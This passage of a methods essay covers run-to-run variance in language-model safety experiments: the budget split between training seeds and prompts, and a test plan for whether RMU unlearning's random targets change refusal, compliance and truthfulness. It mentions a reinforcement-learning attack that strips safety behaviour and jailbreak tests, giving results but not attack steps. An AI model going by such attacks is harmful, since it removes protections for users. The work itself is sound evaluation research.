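For a method that needs training, the number of combinations grows quickly. Three layers, three coefficients, three retain weights, two sampling rules and five vectors make 270 runs. A random sample of 40 would give a fair estimate of the typical result and its spread, but would probably miss rare bad combinations. Researchers should exclude combinations that fail at the method's main purpose, and report how many they excluded.

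The share of combinations that cause harm depends on which values the researcher considered reasonable, so it isn't a probability. Adding ten mild coefficients to the list would make any method look safer.

### What the extra runs cost

Additional draws take almost no compute for steering, a manageable amount for most fine-tuning, and often more than researchers have for reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen model in 30 minutes and LLaVA in 18 minutes on one processor, so ten seeds for each would take eight hours.

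Their reinforcement learning needed more compute, and they had only two processors, so they cut each training step from 256 prompts with 16 answers each to 32 prompts with 8 answers each. They trained one policy with a KL penalty and one without, then compared how much safety their attack removed from each. For Qwen, the attack removed 54.9 points with the penalty and 57.1 without, which they took as a sign that the penalty matters. For LLaVA, it removed more with the penalty (48.3 points) than without (47.2). Each of the 87 items left for testing is worth 1.1 points, so the gaps are only one or two answers. With a single run per setting, gaps this small don't show whether the penalty matters.

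Statistical tests on one trained model don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Manoranjan and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for nearly all their comparisons between trained models, calculated from results on individual prompts. These show that those particular models differ, but a new training run could give a different result.

Given a fixed budget, a researcher has to divide it between draws and prompts. If one training run costs as much as $C$ answers, and $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of a single answer's outcome, the most precise estimate of the mean effect comes from testing each draw on

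$$m = \sqrt{C\,\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_\delta^2}}$$

requests. In the earlier example, with 8% compliance and a draw effect of 2.7 points, a run that costs as much as 2,000 answers calls for about 450 requests per draw. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another draw.

The right amount of testing also depends on the claim. A developer who will release one model can measure that model thoroughly and doesn't need to know how other runs would have turned out. Researchers who recommend a method need to know how much results vary between runs, because each user's run will be a new random draw. If they can do only one run, they can still list the defaults, publish the seed and the weights, and limit their conclusions to the model they trained.

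### A test plan for an unlearning target

The following plan tests whether RMU's random target is neutral in Zephyr-7B, using the published layer (7), coefficient (6.5) and retain weight (1200). It tests two claims, that RMU changes each side behavior by less than 2 points on average and that the standard deviation between vectors is below 2 points.

The side behaviors are MMLU accuracy, TruthfulQA accuracy, valid sentiment labels, choice of stereotyped words, refusal of 400 harmless requests, and compliance with 400 harmful requests, both plain and with jailbreaks. WMDP confirms that each model has forgotten the hazardous material. All targets have the same length:

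| Target | Order of training data | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| New vectors from RMU's rule | Fixed | 20 |
| New isotropic vectors | Fixed | 20 |
| One vector from RMU's rule | New each time | 10 |
| Differences between random activations | Fixed | 10 |
| Refusal and truthfulness vectors and their opposites | Fixed | 4 |
| Vector with all entries equal, and its opposite | Fixed | 2 |
| Average activation on ordinary text | Fixed | 1 |

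This makes 67 short training runs. The unmodified model answers every request ten times, because its score enters every comparison.

Suppose the model complies with 10% of the plain harmful requests. With RMU's vectors, compliance averages 14% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and with isotropic vectors, it averages 11% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When only the data order changes, the standard deviation is 1.8 points, which includes the measurement noise.

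RMU's rule then raises compliance by 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 5.5. The whole interval is above 2, so the target isn't inert. Isotropic vectors raise compliance by 1 point, with an interval from about −0.9 to 2.9, which neither supports nor refutes the claim. The two rules differ by 3 points, with a standard error of about 1. This would suggest that the difference comes from the component that all of RMU's vectors share. If so, the vector with equal entries should also raise compliance.

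After subtracting the variance due to data order and measurement, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2.5^2-1.8^2}=1.7$ points between RMU's vectors and $\sqrt{3.5^2-1.8^2}=3.0$ between isotropic ones. The ratio is close to the one half expected from the geometry of RMU's rule. With only 20 draws, an estimate of 1.7 doesn't establish that the true value is below 2, so it would take more runs to show that RMU's vectors are interchangeable.

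The refusal vector and its opposite should change compliance far more than this. If they don't, the coefficient may be too small for any target to have an effect, or the requests may be too easy or too hard to refuse. The runs with activation differences show whether vectors that resemble the model's own activity do more harm than isotropic ones.

The first three rows are worth repeating on Mistral-7B, where random targets have caused the largest side effects so far, and on Phi-1.5, which uses LayerNorm. If the shared component causes the harm, the difference between RMU's vectors and isotropic ones should appear in Mistral-7B. In Phi-1.5, RMU's vectors should behave like isotropic vectors of half the length.
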